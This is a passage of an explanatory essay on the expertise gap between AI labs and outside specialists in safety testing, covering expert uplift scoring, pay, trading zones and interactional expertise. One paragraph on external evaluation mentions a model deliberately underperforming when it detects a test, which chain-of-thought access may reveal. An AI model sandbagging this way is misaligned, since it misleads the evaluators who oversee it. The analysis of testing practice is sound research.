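# Expertise gaps between outside specialists and AI labs in safety evaluation

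## What outside specialists do for AI labs and what each side knows

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new model before releasing it. Some tests check whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and most machine-learning engineers lack the expertise to judge the answers. So labs bring in outside virologists, chemists, mathematicians, lawyers and security researchers. These specialists know their subject, while the lab knows the model, why it wants the work done and what it will do with the results. This is a knowledge asymmetry, in which one party to a bargain knows something relevant to its terms that the other does not. The asymmetry affects which questions the specialists work on, what they earn, what they may publish and how much their judgement counts.

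### One job: scoring a model's help with virology

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers to work with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The experts developed scenarios for a biological catastrophe worse than COVID-19. They then scored the model's uplift, meaning how much it added to what a person could do without it, from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. They also scored the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Anthropic described the exercise that April in the model's system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

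Anthropic decided that a median uplift score of 2 or more would count as a meaningful signal that the model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. For the more serious threshold, which concerns novel weapons, the signal was a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. Anthropic also chose which snapshot (a saved version from some point in training) the experts would see, based on automated tests and its internal knowledge of how the snapshots differed. It gave them a "helpful-only" version, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. The median score was 2, with two biologists giving a 3 and nobody giving a 4.

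This whole process is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly. It defines measurement as assigning a number or category to something, and evaluation as putting the result into context. By those definitions, the virologists supplied the measurement and Anthropic did most of the evaluation.

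The same system card covers several other kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks for comparing models, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images. Benchmark makers often withhold some questions from developers, called a holdout set, to check whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. They may also give the test to human specialists and compare the model's score with theirs, which is called the expert baseline. An uplift study is an experiment on people. In one of Anthropic's, biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol either with a model's help or with the internet alone, and the lab compared how many critical errors each group made.

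Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses, but labs do not use the term consistently. Anthropic calls the virologists' scoring "expert red teaming". OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, reserves the term for stress-testing particular safeguards and has another name for an exercise like Anthropic's. A specialist invited to "red team" a model would therefore have to ask what the lab means by the term.

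### The forms of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) lists "subject-matter expert probing" as one of three kinds of external testing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists tested their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and filled in surveys. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Judging the help to a novice seems harder, since an expert has to imagine not knowing things.

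In what OpenAI calls independent evaluation, an outside team tests a model with its own methods and draws its own conclusions. Such teams tested GPT-5 for long autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking, among other things. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of its own results. The teams working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the model with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. This access matters because a model may underperform on purpose when it detects a test, and the chain of thought may be the only place where this shows.

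In a methodology review, outsiders examine the lab's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, OpenAI trained it further to strengthen its dangerous capabilities. Few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to repeat such work, so over several weeks OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results and collected their recommendations. It changed the procedure in response to some of them and published its reasons for declining others. Such reviewers can catch errors in the lab's reasoning, but they depend on the lab for the evidence.

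OpenAI's division leaves out two kinds of work that go into making the tests. One is writing questions, which for a hard benchmark means writing a problem, a single defensible answer and a worked solution. The other is setting the expert baseline, the human performance against which a model is compared. In September 2026, Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics compared Claude Mythos 5.1's work on an RNA design task with that of 57 people at the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Their performance served as the baseline, and they did not judge the model's work. Anthropic still ran most of its evaluations of that model in-house.

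### How labs find specialists, and what they pay

In 2022, OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to probe GPT-4 over six months. The Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of them. Murgia reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that the experts each worked 10 to 40 hours and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

OpenAI then launched its Red Teaming Network with an open call on 19 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). Applications closed on 1 December. OpenAI (2023) wanted people with no conflicts of interest and demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, such as chemistry, law, child safety or linguistics. It favoured a wide geographic spread and more than one language, and did not require experience with AI. Members could work as little as five hours a year. OpenAI promised payment without stating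 a rate, and warned that the work often came with a non-disclosure agreement or might stay confidential indefinitely. By the release of GPT-4o in 2024, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI was working with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages.

Prize contests reach more people for less money. On 16 September 2024, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*. They encouraged submissions from people who had at least five years in a technical job or were PhD students or above, because undergraduates' questions had proved too easy for the models. They barred questions on virology and weapons. The best 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each, and anyone whose question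 was accepted could become a co-author of the paper.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, describes how the contest for its questions worked. Each question first went to several leading models, and only if they failed did it go on to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the field. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and 2,500 of these, from nearly 1,000 contributors, made up the public exam. There were 550 prizes, so at least three-quarters of the accepted questions earned their writers no money, and many contributors received only co-authorship of the paper.

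A lab can also commission a benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath in mathematics, or hire a specialist testing firm. Haize Labs told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid it to red-team GPT-4o. OpenAI said in its 2025 account of external testing that it offers all its third-party assessors payment, either in money or in free use of its models. It added that some decline and that payment never depends on the results.

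Marketplaces for expert labour have grown alongside these routes. Mercor, founded in 2023, supplies professionals to labs by the hour. Its selection can be quick. Applicants for *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, advertised in October 2026 at $50 to $60 an hour, submit a résumé, have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and complete a short paid assessment. In January 2026 Mercor listed work for biologists with PhDs at $60 to $70 an hour. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a higher-paid project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering PhD-level biology questions, each of which took about two hours. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. By October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

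Advertised pay varies as much between platforms as between professions. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reported median advertised rates of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another for work in law, medicine and finance. Most of these jobs produce training data, so the figures are at best a rough guide to what a virologist on a safety panel earns.

Outside specialists can also work for government institutes instead of as the lab's contractors. OpenAI has voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which test its models for dangerous abilities and probe its safeguards. The institutes can get unusual access. In tests that OpenAI (2026) described in August, AISI worked with a model whose filters for cyberattack requests were turned off, to measure the model's underlying ability.

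### Four things that one side may know and the other not

The lab nearly always knows more about the model than outside specialists do. It has the training history, every snapshot and its own test results, and it decides how much of this to share. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are public or ready for release, and it provides deeper access when it judges that an evaluation needs it. Specialists do learn about a model by using it. Lauren Kahn, who tested GPT-4 for military cyber risks, told Murgia that its answers grew considerably safer over the testing period. But testers usually cannot tell why a model gave a bad answer. The model may not know the subject, the snapshot may be weak, or remaining safeguards may be interfering. Anthropic found that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, and a virologist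 seeing this for the first time could easily mistake it for a lack of knowledge.

Outside specialists know their own subject better than the lab does, and the lab may be unable to check their work. In the September 2026 round, two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. Someone who doesn't know chemistry could not tell who was right. Schwartz and colleagues also point out that machine-learning practitioners struggle to turn concepts from other disciplines into precise specifications for a model.

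Labs have narrowed this gap by hiring. OpenAI has advertised for a biosafety specialist to shape the questions and success criteria for biological red teaming, assess the quality of the reports and turn them into "concise risk calls". Outside specialists' knowledge is also limited. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it was most helpful in areas its user knew least about, and one cautioned that people may miss a model's errors outside their own field.

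The lab knows who is funding the work and what it is for, an intermediary may know, and the specialist often knows least. Members of the GPT-4 red team knew whose model they were testing and why, but a marketplace contractor may know neither. The Verge reported on a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who wrote sample questions and ideal answers through Mercor. According to 凤凰网's Chinese version of the story, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), managers referred only to "the client" and nobody told her what the project was for.

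Outside specialists find it especially hard to tell whether their work will be used to test a model or to train it. Mercor's advertisement for generalists offers work for "a leading AI lab" that includes writing evaluation materials "to train advanced language models". At an event on OpenAI's forum for outside experts in May 2024, the host said that some projects needed entirely new questions that OpenAI would "train or evaluate a model with". The difference matters to both sides because a right answer is poor evidence of ability once a model has trained on the question. A specialist may also be glad to write a safety test but unwilling, or unwilling at the same price, to teach a model the skill that the test is meant to detect.

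The lab knows more than outside experts about how evaluation results will affect a release decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company "may" seek outside experts' input. That framework sets scores in advance that would indicate a dangerous level of ability, but the final determination is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Outside experts therefore cannot predict how their findings will affect a release, and to some extent neither can the lab until it has weighed the other evidence.

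Anthropic publishes its cut-offs, which leaves less to guess, but it can still change what they are used to determine. In April 2026, it conceded that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they all gave experts "significant help" in the sense of making them more productive. By September, it had rewritten the threshold so that it depended on whether a model could substitute for the scarce specialists whose expertise such a weapon requires. But the experts' scale still ran from 0 to 4, with almost the same description for each score.

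## Trading zones: how groups cooperate without sharing a language

Anthropic and its virologists could agree that a model had scored a 2 without agreeing on what that score should mean for the model's release. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, calls the setting for this kind of cooperation a trading zone. In a trading zone, groups with different practices coordinate locally without agreeing on what the things they exchange mean. Galison developed the idea to explain how physicists work with each other.

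### The problem Galison set out to solve

The logical positivists, philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that plain reports of observation gave every science a common language that would survive changes in theory. Their critics in the 1950s and 1960s, above all Thomas Kuhn, answered that observations depend on theory. Kuhn argued that a scientific revolution replaces one paradigm (a community's shared framework of concepts, methods and laws) with another, and that nobody can fully translate between the two.

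Neither picture matched the physics Galison had studied. *Trading Zone* describes theorists, experimenters and instrument makers as separate subcultures with their own journals and conferences. Major changes came at different times in each. For instance, experimenters could still understand their earlier work after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Galison hoped this staggering would explain why physics is so stable, since experiment could carry on while theory changed. But the more separate he made the three groups, the harder it was to explain how they talked to each other. Theorists and experimenters often disagreed about which entities existed and what counted as evidence for them, so by Kuhn's criteria they should have been unable to understand each other.

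In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison recounts how he drew on studies of people who trade across language borders to explain how groups cooperate without sharing a language. These traders usually develop an interlanguage rather than translate everything. It may be a jargon of a few shared terms, a pidgin with enough structure for particular tasks, or a creole rich enough to grow up speaking. Biochemistry became like a creole: it began with borrowings from chemistry and biology, and students can now train in it from the start. Many interlanguages never become creoles. Some Korean-English pidgins from the Korean War, for example, disappeared when the fighting stopped.

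This is possible because a trade needs very little agreement. Two people exchanging a salt shaker for a statuette only have to agree on the swap, though the statuette may be a religious object to one and an ornament to the other. Galison calls this thin description. Two physicists with rival theories can look at the same particle tracks and agree that a neutrino hit an electron, while disagreeing about much of the underlying physics.

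Specialists also simplify their language when they speak to outsiders, and Galison calls this simplified language out-talk. For example, in the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on particle physics. One volume taught experimenters to draw certain diagrams and turn them into calculations by fixed rules, while the proofs and difficult exceptions were in a separate volume for theorists. Out-talk leaves out the reasons behind the rules, but it isn't necessarily easy. Some calculations in the experimenters' volume were harder than the proofs in the theorists' volume.

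### Wartime radar and a disputed number

During the Second World War, American theoretical physicists worked with radio engineers to build radar. The engineers needed the physicists' help to design effective microwave circuits, and the physicists had no experience of building the apparatus. To deal with complicated components, the engineers replaced each one, on paper, with a simpler "equivalent circuit" that gave the same output for the same input, and ignored everything else about the component.

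The physicist Julian Schwinger spent part of the Second World War working out equivalent circuits for microwave devices. Afterwards he took the same approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. He learned to ignore aspects of a particle collision that made no difference to the final state. This became the basis of his work on renormalisation, the technique that gets finite predictions from the theory, whose calculations had kept producing infinities. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan, reached similar results. Both men later said that radar had influenced their physics, which is good evidence of a connection but doesn't show how much the physics would have differed without it.

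In Galison's other main example, nobody was in charge. Geometers had long tried to count the curves of each degree that fit in a certain mathematical space. They had found 2,875 of the first degree and 609,250 of the second. For the third degree, two Norwegian mathematicians wrote a computer program and by 1990 had an answer of 2,682,549,425. Meanwhile, a group of string theorists, physicists who model particles as tiny strings, got 317,206,375 by a method that the geometers found incomprehensible. The Norwegians then discovered an error in their program, and after fixing it they got the physicists' number.

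At first, the two groups had only n3 in common, which Galison describes as the smallest trading zone imaginable. But the geometers now had reason to learn how the physicists had so quickly found what had taken geometers decades, and the physicists wanted to understand the spaces their strings would occupy. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

The n3 dispute was unusually easy to settle because both sides were calculating the same quantity and one side could find the mistake in its program. When the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed about it, they had no program to check for errors. The geometers and string theorists also had similar professional standing, which outside specialists and labs generally do not.

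### When one side is much stronger

"Trade" suggests a voluntary bargain between equals, so one objection to the word is that it hides differences in power. Galison replies that even very unequal groups change each other. French Impressionism drew on Japanese prints, and jazz drew on West African music, though historians used to write as if London had remade Delhi without changing itself. In the radar programme, the physicists had the prestige and controlled the work, but the engineers still changed how the physicists calculated. Galison can imagine a gap in power so wide that nothing passes from the weaker side to the stronger, but he doubts that any real case is like this, since even slaveholding societies took a great deal from the culture of the people they enslaved.

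I don't think this fully meets the objection, because influence in both directions does not make a bargain fair, as the slaveholding example shows. Schwinger's debt to the engineers doesn't show what they earned or how much say they had. The engineers also knew what radar was for, an advantage that many outside specialists lack.

Some linguists hold that when unequal groups form an interlanguage, the weaker group often supplies the syntax (the rules for combining words) and the stronger group supplies the vocabulary. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, where the engineers supplied methods of calculation and the physicists supplied terms, though he says the pattern may not be universal.

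Applied to AI evaluation, where the lab is usually the stronger party, this suggests the hypothesis that labs would supply words such as "uplift" and "elicitation" (drawing out a model's best performance, for example with better prompts or tools). Outside specialists would supply the rules for using those words. For example, they would insist that a claim of uplift needs a comparison group, or decide which errors ruin a laboratory protocol.

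There are already reasons for doubt. "Red teaming" was a military term before the labs adopted it, so some of the vocabulary came from outside. The experts who tested Mythos Preview developed the scenarios, but Anthropic set the thresholds and chose the snapshot, so the lab supplied much of the syntax too. A proper test would trace, across many evaluations, who introduced each term and who designed each procedure. If the labs supplied both, outside specialists have less influence than the radar engineers had.

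### Four types of trading zone

Radar and n3 differ in how the parties came to cooperate and in what happened to their cultures afterwards. In 2007 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Michael Gorman of the University of Virginia, made these two differences the axes of a grid. One axis is whether the parties cooperate willingly or under coercion. The other is whether they end up with one culture (homogeneous) or keep their separate ones (heterogeneous).

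| | One culture at the end | Separate cultures at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Inter-language: chemists and biologists create biochemistry | Fractionated: amateurs and professionals build a museum collection |
| **Coerced** | Subversive: Microsoft Windows becomes the system everyone has to use | Enforced: slaves row a galley |

Galison's interlanguages belong in the top left. In a fractionated zone, the parties share only part of each other's world. They may share an object that each uses in its own way, or some of them may have interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's spoken language without the ability to do its work. In a subversive zone, one culture gradually displaces the others until adopting it is normal. In an enforced zone, the stronger party keeps its knowledge to itself, and the weaker learns just enough to carry out instructions.

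Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, add a milder version of the enforced type, which they call the deliverables model. Their example is the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that physicists measure with sensitive detectors. A contractor who installs a seismometer near a detector doesn't need to know that the detector exists, or that physicists will use the seismometer's readings to discard data spoiled by ground vibrations. Only the buyer has to understand how the parts fit together. The journalist who wrote sample answers through Mercor for an unnamed "client" was in much the same position as the contractor.

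Buying expertise works badly when the buyer can't say in advance exactly what it needs. Collins and Evans learned this when their group at Cardiff hired a software firm to build a program for their experiments. They expected the firm to adapt as it came to understand the research. The firm delivered what the group had specified and charged extra for changes, so the group eventually employed its own programmer. Collins and colleagues conclude that expertise of this kind "should be *absorbed* in one way or another rather than purchased". One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but the problem seems likely to recur in AI evaluation, because a lab that doesn't know virology can't fully specify a good virology test.

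The enforced cell combines being unable to leave with not knowing what the work is for, and these matter separately here. Both are true of a galley slave, while a consultant may be just as ignorant of the purpose but can turn the job down. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that payment is less brutal than slavery, but they group the two because in both cases only one side understands what the work is for. A specialist's freedom to refuse work from a lab is much less useful without the information that would give them a reason to refuse.

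*In Praise of Fractionated Trading Zones*, by Pandza, Whittington and Hautz, argues for fractionated zones using three innovations in business strategy that academics, companies and consultants developed together. One was a chart that sorts a company's businesses into "stars", "cash cows" and so on. By the end of the 1970s, 45 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used some version of it, and none of the three professions had absorbed the others. But the paper covers only successful cases, so its evidence can't show that fractionated zones succeed more often than other kinds.

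A collaboration can also move from one cell to another. Before gravitational waves were detected, the physicists looking for them and the astronomers who would point telescopes at the source were separate communities. Astronomers complained that the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) was a physics experiment and should not be called an observatory. The physicists sent some of their members to spend time among astronomers and report back on how they thought. These ambassadors could tell their colleagues, for example, that astronomers would rather receive too many alerts than too few. After the first detections, the two fields began to merge, which moved the collaboration from the fractionated cell towards the inter-language one.

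Merging can harm the weaker party. Littlefield, Fitzgerald and colleagues' *Contextualizing neuro-collaborations* (2014) describes a five-year brain-imaging project on lie detection that brought together a neuroscientist, a humanist and several social scientists. They place collaborations like theirs between fractionated and subversive trading zones, and worry that such work will turn into plain neuroscience. They quote the 2007 paper's warning that once a new discipline has its own departments and textbooks, recruits have to drop the ideas they brought with them. A virologist who spends years writing test questions to a lab's specifications might drift in the same way, and come to think of virology as only what a benchmark can score.

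Outside pressure can also change a collaboration. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016), in *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, interviewed people at a British research funder that had brought applied scientists and social scientists together to think about the effects of new technology. The funder did this partly because it feared a public controversy like the one over agricultural biotechnology. The paper distinguishes such wider pressures from the local arrangements through which they take effect, such as the funder's advisory panel. A law on AI testing could likewise change what a lab asks of its outside specialists, even if neither wanted the change.

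### Boundary objects and a single benchmark question

The museum in the grid is the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how environments shape evolution, so he needed specimens from amateur collectors, trappers and university scientists. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) credit the museum's success to Grinnell's strict instructions for collecting and labelling, and to what they call boundary objects, which several groups use in different ways but all recognise as the same thing.

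The form that went with each specimen is an example. *Boundary Object* (2004), a blog commentary on the paper, explains that scientists needed an accurate form for their research, and an amateur could take pride in it as a sign of competence. A trapper had to complete it to collect a bounty. Standardised forms are one of Star and Griesemer's four kinds of boundary object. The others are repositories (indexed collections), ideal types (simplified descriptions such as diagrams) and coincident boundaries, where groups share an outline, such as the map of California, and fill it in differently.

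Galison sees boundary objects as a limiting case of his own theory, in which the groups share items but no rules for combining them. The museum's collections never became a field of their own the way biochemistry did. People who use a boundary object also don't need a common aim. Sims points out in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy* that some people in an organisation like the museum may just want a job or enjoy natural history.

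A benchmark question can work in the same way, with the same wording and answer serving different purposes for different groups. Suppose a virologist writes one about why a cell culture died, with a photograph, one correct answer and an explanation. For the virologist, the question condenses years of failed experiments into something a novice would get wrong. It may also bring a fee or authorship. The lab has thousands of such questions and cares most about whether this one separates a stronger model from a weaker one, so a question that every model answers correctly is nearly useless to it, however good the virology. A regulator would want to know whether a model that passes could help someone cause harm, and might never read the question.

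The museum comparison fails in one important way. A zoologist can measure a preserved mouse without making it less useful to the next person, but training a model on the virologist's question spoils that question as a test. The regulator may then be relying on a score that has lost much of its meaning, and neither the regulator nor the virologist can tell from the question that this has happened.

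### Safety cases as a meeting point

Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately building a trading zone around safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Nuclear engineers already make arguments of this kind. American regulators expect a new reactor design to have a theoretical frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and engineers estimate that frequency by working through the sequences of failures that could damage the core.

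Under the proposal, the safety case would be the boundary object. Applied scientists would build it from tests and experiments, basic scientists would draw research questions from its gaps, and policymakers would treat it as a standard to write into law. This is meant to let the three groups start working together before they share a language.

The proposers concede two weaknesses. Nobody can yet make a rigorous safety case for a very advanced AI system, so the object at the centre of their proposal is still hypothetical. They are also using a theory meant for analysing collaborations to plan one. A commenter added that in the proposal's main example, wartime radar, governments had a single urgent goal and the means to organise everyone around it, and that safe AI might need "big science" on that scale. One of the proposers replied that they were more optimistic about worlds with large-scale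 coordination among experts, but were still working out how governments, companies and universities should fit together.

I think the objection still stands. Galison's n3 story shows that a trading zone can form without a government behind it, but the geometers and physicists each wanted something the other had, and neither had a product to release. The proposal also gives no separate role to the virologists and security researchers whose judgements would be evidence in a safety case. They could end up supplying deliverables for an argument that other people control.

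### What the theory describes, and what it leaves unmeasured

A 2026 sociological study calls AI safety itself a trading zone, and the description fits much of what labs and outside specialists do. The idea explains how a panel can produce usable scores even when its members and the lab disagree about what the scores imply. It also draws attention to inequality that people planning a collaboration may prefer not to discuss. *Engaged Medical Humanities* uses it this way, arguing that guidelines for research partnerships assume stable, reciprocal relations and miss differences in power.

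Trading zones are hard to measure. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) looks for them in a network of scientific papers, using shared references to find links between disciplines. This method can show where two fields meet, but not whether their members understood each other. It would also miss most expert work for AI labs, much of which is confidential and produces no paper. Counting shared words doesn't show whether people understand each other either. Murphy and colleagues put the size of a pidgin at a few hundred words, but a virologist and an engineer can both say "uplift" every day and mean different things by it.

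Galison leaves open why some trading zones succeed and others fail. He cites a study of disputes over water in Florida's Everglades, where regulators, tribes, farmers and environmentalists agreed on a limited set of recommendations while keeping their opposing values. He would like to know what made this agreement possible, because the answer might help people reach others like it.

The biggest limitation of the trading zone idea for studying knowledge asymmetry is that, under its definition, a trade counts as successful coordination if both sides agree to the swap, whatever each of them knew. Suppose a chemist sells a lab 20 worked problems, believing they are for a safety test, and the lab uses them to train a model. Both sides got what they agreed to exchange, so by Galison's account the trading zone worked. Researchers would need contracts, interviews and experiments to find out what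 the chemist knew when they agreed, and whether knowing more would have led them to charge more or refuse.

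## Interactional expertise and the experiments that test it

A chemist who knew how labs use test questions would have asked what the 20 problems were for before selling them. A person can know that much without being able to build a model. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who created the grid of trading zones with a third researcher, have spent much of their careers studying how well a person can understand a field without doing its work.

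### Fluency without practice

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, fluency in its spoken language. People acquire contributory expertise by working alongside those who already have it, and they usually pick up the language as they go. Someone with only interactional expertise has learned the language from years of conversation.

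Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. For more than 40 years he has followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to most of their conferences. By the late 1990s he could talk physics with them, although he had never built a detector or done their calculations.

In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether the project understood noise well enough to build its detectors at full size. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the necessary level, and that the four-kilometre detector's extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the full-size detector would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it might bring new noise, but he regarded this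 as a matter of hard work, not fundamental physics. Collins had raised a question that Barish had to answer, but he didn't think this entitled him to a say in the decision. He later wrote that decisions in such specialised science should stay with the scientists who take responsibility for them.

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that peer reviewers and managers of large projects depend on interactional expertise, because they have rarely done the work they are judging. He watched technical committees at the US National Science Foundation and noticed that members discussed the results of other people's experiments and calculations but did none in the room. An AI lab's safety committee is in much the same position when it reads a virology panel's scores.

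Collins and Evans also make a bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, which says that someone with the fullest interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test that uses language alone. Under this hypothesis, a person who had been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could understand tennis as well as a lifelong player just by talking with players at great length. Other people would still have to play tennis for there to be a language of tennis to learn.

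They call this a conjecture and admit that it is hard to test. Someone who fails may have had too little contact with the experts, and someone who passes may have learned partly by watching or doing. Real cases usually mix conversation with watching or doing. Cardiff University's *Publications* summarises a study by Rodrigo Ribeiro of three interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company transfer technology to Brazil over more than 30 years. The interpreters became fluent in the language of steel-making, but they also spent much of their time close to people making steel.

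### Why reading is a poor substitute for contact

Much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, skill that nobody can fully write down. Soviet-era physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the result. Collins attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge and classified what one scientist can learn by visiting another's laboratory. Scientists deliberately conceal some of this knowledge, or leave it out of papers for lack of space. They can convey some of it only by pointing to it or demonstrating it. They also pass some on without either person noticing, as when the visitor copies a habit that turns out to matter.

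The category most relevant to AI evaluation is what Collins calls mismatched salience, in which the host doesn't realise that the visitor needs to be told something and the visitor doesn't know what to ask. A lab that hides nothing could therefore answer all of a virologist's questions and still leave out the most important fact.

Reading a published paper also doesn't show an outsider what specialists think of it. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, published a paper linking his early claimed detections to bursts of gamma rays. The physicists in the field ignored it, but an outsider couldn't have known that from the journal.

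The same problem can do great harm. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, told members of parliament that a large scientific literature described the HIV drug AZT as dangerous, and urged them to read it on the internet. His government kept the drug out of the public programme to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Martin Weinel, a sociologist at Cardiff, argues that Mbeki had read real papers but lacked the expertise to see that the claims came from a few mavericks whom mainstream scientists had rejected. Past expertise is not enough either. According to Collins and Evans, Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, two scientists whose expertise was out of date, contributed to Mbeki's decision.

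### How the Imitation Game works

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted Alan Turing's proposal for testing machine intelligence. Their Imitation Game has three players, who sit apart and communicate in writing:

1. The judge, who has the expertise in question, writes a question and sends it to two hidden people.
2. One of them has the same expertise and answers naturally. The other lacks it and pretends to have it.
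3. The judge compares the answers and asks more questions, typically six to eight in all.
4. The judge decides which player is the pretender, says how confident they are, and gives reasons.

If judges can't tell the two apart, the pretender has shown fluency in the judges' language. The researchers usually run the game in both directions. Colour-blind people should be good at passing as colour-perceiving, because they have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People with normal colour vision rarely hear colour-blind people discuss what they see, so they should be worse at passing as colour-blind.

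The researchers score each set of games by taking the proportion of right guesses and subtracting the proportion of wrong ones. A score of 0 is what guessing would produce, and 1 means that the judges were always right. Collins's slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give these results:

| Subject | Pretenders with long exposure | Judges' score | Pretenders with little exposure | Judges' score |
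|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Colour-blind people | 0.05 | Colour-perceiving people | 0.33 |
| Pitch | People with perfect pitch | 0.00 | People without it | 0.73 |
| Sight | Blind people | 0.13 | Sighted people | 0.86 |

In all three experiments the difference was in the predicted direction and statistically significant. A comparison between men and women gave scores of 0.10 and 0.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result also fits the theory, since men and women talk to each other all the time.

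The experiments used small numbers of participants, and the judges could be badly wrong about what gave a pretender away. In one game about tennis, four people read the same exchange about Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system, and split evenly over which player was blind. A larger problem here is that the successful pretenders had a lifetime of exposure, so their results are weak evidence of what a virologist could learn about AI models in a few weeks.

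### Passing as a physicist

Collins's own test is closer to the case of a specialist who learns a second field as an adult. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. One was whether a spherical detector would be equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

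This is impressive but limited evidence. It concerns one person, and seven questions cover very little of a field, so "can't tell" may partly reflect a short test. The organisers also banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the answers to remove stylistic clues.

Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, objected in particular to the test's ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists don't use mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental physicist in the field, who said mathematics was central to his work. Collins has since asked physicists how closely they followed the mathematics in the last paper they read, and concluded that a field needs some accomplished mathematicians but that not everyone in it has to be one. That may be true,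 but it doesn't make passing the test evidence of complete understanding. A security researcher who could discuss AI models fluently but not read the statistics in an evaluation would miss many of the errors worth finding.

### A later test with 221 judges

The most useful check by other researchers is *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), which asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who had little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get about safely. The specialists are the interesting group because they know blindness through their work rather than from being blind.

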